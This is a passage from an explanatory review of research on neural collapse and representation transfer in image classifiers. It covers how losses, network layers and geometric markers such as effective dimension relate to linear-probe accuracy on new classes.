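Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept the training classes fixed and varied the loss. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then fitted linear probes to the last layer's representations of eight other image collections. Their measure of *class separation* is

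R² = 1 − d_within/d_total,

where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total the average over all images. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, R² is 0.4. A fully collapsed layer scores 1.

The table shows five of the nine losses. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability, and cosine softmax uses the directions of the representations and output weights but not their lengths.

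| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe on food | Probe on cars | Probe on pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

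All eight alternatives separated the ImageNet classes more than ordinary cross-entropy did, and seven of them significantly improved ImageNet accuracy. But the more a loss separated the classes, the worse its probes did on average (rank correlation −0.93).

Because losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting of the cosine loss, its temperature. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, while class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is the best evidence in the dispute because the networks had the same design and training images, and about the same ImageNet accuracy.

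Slightly more separation did help on the pets collection, but 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so most of the task was not new. Separation also helped when the researchers discarded the output layer and relearned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40 images of each. They describe highly separated representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

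Adapting the whole network to the new task, called *fine-tuning*, largely removes the harm. After fine-tuning, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses. This may be because the differences between the losses, as measured by CKA, were clear only in roughly the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes the late layers most.

### How the two results fit together

Galanti and colleagues found that good transfer is associated with tight clusters on the *new* classes. This is compatible with the results on losses, which concern clusters on the *trained* classes, because training can tighten one set of clusters while loosening the other.

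Suppose a layer has one unit for the shape of a dog's muzzle and one for its coat. Beagles and dalmatians differ on average by 2 on the coat unit and not at all on the muzzle unit, and dogs within each breed vary on each unit with a standard deviation of 0.5. V for the two breeds is then 0.125. If the network learns to group all dogs together by shrinking the coat unit's activity to a tenth of its original size, dogs as a whole form a tighter cluster, but V for the two breeds rises to 6.3.

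The coat information remains because the difference between the breeds and the variation within them have shrunk together. With enough examples, a probe could give the coat unit a large weight and separate the breeds as well as before. With only five dogs of each breed, however, the breeds' average muzzle values will typically differ by about 0.3 by chance, which is more than the remaining coat difference of 0.2. Penalising large weights, as the probes in the experiments on losses do, also limits how much a probe can amplify a small difference. Strong compression can therefore make a new class hard to learn long before the information is gone.

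Studies that deliberately changed class separation and then tested networks with few examples don't agree either. Kornblith and colleagues cite a study by Goldblum and colleagues in which more separation helped, and one by Liu and colleagues in which less separation helped.

### The tunnel effect

If training removes detail that new classes need, probes on earlier layers should distinguish those classes better than probes on the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Tunnel Effect*, using deep networks trained on small images. A probe reached 95% of the final accuracy on the trained classes by layer 7 of 19 in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, and by layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet-34. They call the layers up to this point the *extractor* and the remaining layers the *tunnel*.

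In the tunnel, the accuracy of probes for the trained classes hardly improves, but the representations become much simpler. In the VGG-19, the numerical rank of the whole layer falls to about ten, the number of trained classes. The researchers also trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. Accuracy on these new classes was usually highest just before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank.

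Making a multi-layer perceptron deeper lengthened only its tunnel, which always started at the fourth layer. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel. Resetting the tunnel's weights to their starting values made the network much worse at its own task, so the tunnel still contributes to that task.

These networks were trained only on 32 × 32 pixel images in 10 or 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, examined a wider range, with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each network and collection of new classes, they divided the last layer's probe accuracy by the best layer's. If the best layer gets 60% right and the last layer 45%, the last layer retains 75% of the best layer's accuracy.

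Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average, which the researchers call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones and 4 retained at least 95%. The number of training classes had the largest effect on this measure. Augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images) had the second-largest effect, raising the average share retained from 64% to 78%. Larger images also helped. In one design, the tunnel began at layer 9 with 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224-pixel images.

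Widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed no tunnel, except for ResNet-50. The comparison of losses relied mainly on ResNet-50, but its main findings also held for Inception v3. The two studies also measured different things. A network has no tunnel if its last layer is its best one for new classes, but that layer may still be worse than the last layer of a network trained with another loss.

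### Limiting collapse in one part and inducing it in another

Tight clusters also make it easier to detect images that belong to none of the network's classes, a separate task from transfer, because they leave large gaps between classes for unfamiliar images to fall into. In their 2025 paper, Harun and colleagues therefore tried to limit collapse in the *encoder*, which makes up most of the network, and to induce it in a *projector*, two extra layers between the encoder and the output.

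To limit collapse, they added a penalty to the loss,

−(1/N) Σ ln dₙ,

where dₙ is the distance from the nth of N representations to its nearest neighbour, after scaling all of them to length 1. Doubling a distance of 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as doubling a distance of 0.5, so the pressure to spread out is strongest on representations that nearly coincide. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activity using the other images in the same training batch, with a method that treats each image separately. In the projector, they fixed the weights in a simplex equiangular tight frame, the arrangement that class means approach in neural collapse, and never trained them.

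The networks learned 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives each part's NC1, where lower values mean tighter classes, and two errors averaged over eight other image datasets. Transfer error is the error of linear probes on the new classes. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network classifies as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Network | Part | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
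|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.54% | 94.92% |
| | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.42% | 97.40% |
| | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.68% | 90.17% |
| | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

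In all three designs, the encoder transfers better to new classes and the projector is better at detecting unfamiliar images. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the mean transfer error is 52.63% from the encoder and 63.53% from the projector, while the detection errors are 90.89% and 83.16% respectively. Detection is poor in all three designs, and even the best projector misses almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

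The comparison with ordinary networks supports the method less well. Harun and colleagues report that the method improves transfer by 1.70 to 7.69 percentage points. That range covers VGG17 and ResNet18 but not ViT-Tiny, where the error fell by only 0.05 points even though the encoder is far less collapsed than the ordinary network. ViT-Tiny's projector is also slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network, but its transfer error is 11 points higher.

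NC1 can't explain these differences, so something else about the layers must matter. It could be the projector's fixed weights, its greater distance from the input, or normalisation. Putting batch normalisation back into the VGG17 encoder raised its transfer error from 41.85% to 51.96%, above the ordinary network's 49.54%, although the encoder was still less collapsed than the ordinary network (an NC1 of 1.40). The experiments show that one network can serve both purposes by using different layers, but not that the amount of collapse determines how well a layer transfers.

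### A sweep of CIFAR-10 networks

Most of the work on tunnels and on controlling collapse compares layers *within* a network. Choosing among several trained networks requires a measure that is comparable across networks, preferably one that doesn't need examples of the new classes. Chou and colleagues looked for such measures, which they call *markers* by analogy with blood pressure or cholesterol in medicine.

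The researchers trained networks from five families (ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10, using two training algorithms. For each combination of design and algorithm, they tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with three random starts for each setting, giving 48 networks. All the networks correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images, so they looked similar by the usual standard of accuracy.

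The researchers then froze each network, trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100 and recorded the probe's accuracy on test images. For some designs they also used ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Probe accuracy varied widely among networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

They correlated this accuracy with markers computed only from CIFAR-10:

- accuracy on CIFAR-10, and measures of how confident the network's answers were
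- simple statistics of the last hidden layer, such as the share of active units and the average distance between representations
- NC1, numerical rank and the participation ratio within each class
- the GLUE measures, including effective dimension and utility (which is low when a layer compresses its classes further than separating them requires)

Accuracy and the simple statistics were weak and inconsistent predictors. The participation ratio, effective dimension and utility predicted probe accuracy well in every design, and *higher* values went with better performance on new classes. NC1 was less consistent. Numerical rank predicted probe accuracy in most cases but failed in some, such as VGG-19 with one training algorithm. The pattern was similar whether the researchers computed the markers from training or test images.

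Chou and colleagues suspect that NC1 and numerical rank predict less well because they are not designed around the task of separating classes. The participation ratio doesn't fit this explanation, because it isn't designed around that task either but was among the best predictors.

The sweep shows that the markers predict transfer, but it doesn't show that they affect it. Weight decay, for example, could reduce both the effective dimension and the probe's accuracy through separate mechanisms. A researcher could check this by training networks with the same settings from different random starts and seeing whether those with higher effective dimension still transfer better.

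### Corrupted images of trained classes

The same markers did not apply to altered images of the trained classes. Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks, with their original output layers, on CIFAR-10C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as added noise, fog and changes in brightness.

Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor here, although it didn't always work. The geometric markers showed different patterns for different corruptions. The published results cover six of the 19 corruption types: noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression.

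In these experiments, a low effective dimension predicted poor performance on new classes but did not reliably predict performance in fog or noise, so it is not a general sign of fragility. This difference makes sense if compression mainly removes variation *within* the trained classes, which the original task does not need but new classes may.

### Choosing between pretrained networks

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues used 20 network designs from the PyTorch library, which offers two sets of ImageNet-trained weights for each. The second set is always more accurate on ImageNet. To find out which set would transfer better, they trained probes on nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

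If one version's effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the measurement error, they predicted that it would do better on all nine collections. Otherwise, they made no prediction. For example, the first version of RegNet X 16GF has an effective dimension of 10.5, and the second has 8.8. The first version is less accurate on ImageNet (80.1% against 82.7%) but classifies 41.8% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 28.0% for the second.

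The prediction was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy is right only 37.22% of the time, according to the paper.

According to the text, the markers favoured the first version for 14 designs and the second for one. The results table lists only 14 designs, 13 for the first version and one for the second, which fits the 126 comparisons at nine per design. The 37.22% appears to cover all 20 designs, because it equals 67 of their 180 comparisons. Recounting the 126 comparisons from the listed accuracies gives a fairer picture.

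| Designs | Comparisons | Markers correct | Always choosing the first version | Choosing higher ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Wide ResNet | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 126 | 92 | 85 | 40 |

One comparison is a tie and counts as an error in every column. ImageNet accuracy predicts only 32% of the same comparisons correctly, so the mismatch made the markers' advantage look smaller than it was.

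But always choosing the first version, without measuring anything, would be right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, only seven fewer than the markers. The markers' predictions differ from this simple rule only for the Wide ResNet, so their entire lead comes from that one design. Getting it right is encouraging, since the simple rule failed there, but a single case is not much evidence. The nine comparisons for each design also aren't independent, because they all test one prediction about the same pair of networks. The 126 comparisons therefore test only 14 predictions, eight of them about closely related RegNets.

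The two versions also differ in their training recipes, and the newer ones can include label smoothing and stronger augmentation. Kornblith and colleagues found that label smoothing alone increases class separation and makes probes worse on most collections. The recipe could therefore lower both the effective dimension and the transfer accuracy. The markers would still be useful for spotting such a recipe when it is undocumented, but their success with these pairs doesn't show that they would work for networks that differ in other ways.

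Each of the three vision transformers has two versions, which start from the same pretraining on an image collection much larger than ImageNet. One version adds only a linear classifier for ImageNet, and the other fine-tunes the whole network on it. By the markers, the first version of all three models should perform better on unseen classes, but this was correct in only 12 of 27 comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. For the largest model, it was correct in one of nine comparisons.

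The markers failed in 19 of the 99 comparisons outside the vision transformers, and eight of these failures involved pets, more than any other collection. Many of the pet breeds are ImageNet classes, so stronger specialisation in ImageNet can help, as in the comparison of losses. This explains some of the errors in the convolutional networks. Without the pets, the markers were right in 88 of 112 comparisons, or 79%.

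Some other markers and pairs of markers predicted performance slightly better than effective dimension and utility. The alternatives, which included NC1, numerical rank and the participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76%. Chou and colleagues say they were not trying to find the single best marker. When they fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, both versions reached similar accuracy, though the first sometimes learned faster.

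### Why a higher dimension isn't always better

Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but transfer poorly, so a higher dimension does not always mean better transfer.

A random network passes on much of the variation in its input, including lighting, background and position. This variation adds directions in which images of the same class differ, without making the classes easier to tell apart. Training first has to organise it so that a linear probe can use it, and further compression starts to remove useful detail only after that. Effective dimension falls in both phases, so a value of 10 could come from a network that has kept useful detail or from one that has hardly learned anything.

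Chou and colleagues therefore limit their claim to networks with similar accuracy on the trained classes. This restriction is sensible, but the pretrained versions differ in ImageNet accuracy by one to four percentage points, and nobody has established how large the difference can be before the rule fails. The best dimension probably lies between that of an untrained network and that of a fully collapsed one, and it will depend on how much extra detail the new classes require.

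### Are shortcuts the cause?

A network learns a *shortcut* when it relies on a feature that correlates with the label in training but not elsewhere. The standard example is a network that recognises cows on pasture but not on a beach, because it has learned to use the grass. Chou and colleagues suggest that low effective dimension and low utility are signs of shortcut learning, since they indicate that the network relies on few features and uses them inefficiently.

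Their experiments do not test this hypothesis. They did not identify a shortcut in any of the networks or check whether networks with a lower dimension relied more on backgrounds. They leave a firmer theoretical basis for the link between compression and overspecialised features to future work.

There are also reasons to doubt it. A network can rely on few features without relying on the wrong ones. If it told dogs from cats only by their muzzles, it would have a very simple representation and would work equally well whether the animal was on a beach or a sofa. It would still fail to separate beagles from dalmatians, so overspecialisation can explain poor transfer without any shortcut. Conversely, a network that responds to backgrounds could have a high effective dimension, because the backgrounds within a class vary in many ways.

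Failing to recognise a cow on a beach also differs from the failures that the markers predict, because cows are a trained class and only their surroundings have changed. If a low dimension indicated shortcuts, it should predict errors on altered images of trained classes, but plain accuracy was the better predictor for corrupted images. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because noise and fog don't remove the grass that a network may use as a shortcut.

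To test the shortcut explanation directly, a researcher could build a shortcut into the training images by putting most dogs on a green background and most cats on a blue one. The researcher would vary how reliably colour predicts the class from network to network, and match the networks for accuracy on ordinary test images. Swapping the backgrounds would then show how much each network relies on colour. If the explanation is right, the networks that fail after the swap should be the ones with low effective dimension and utility.
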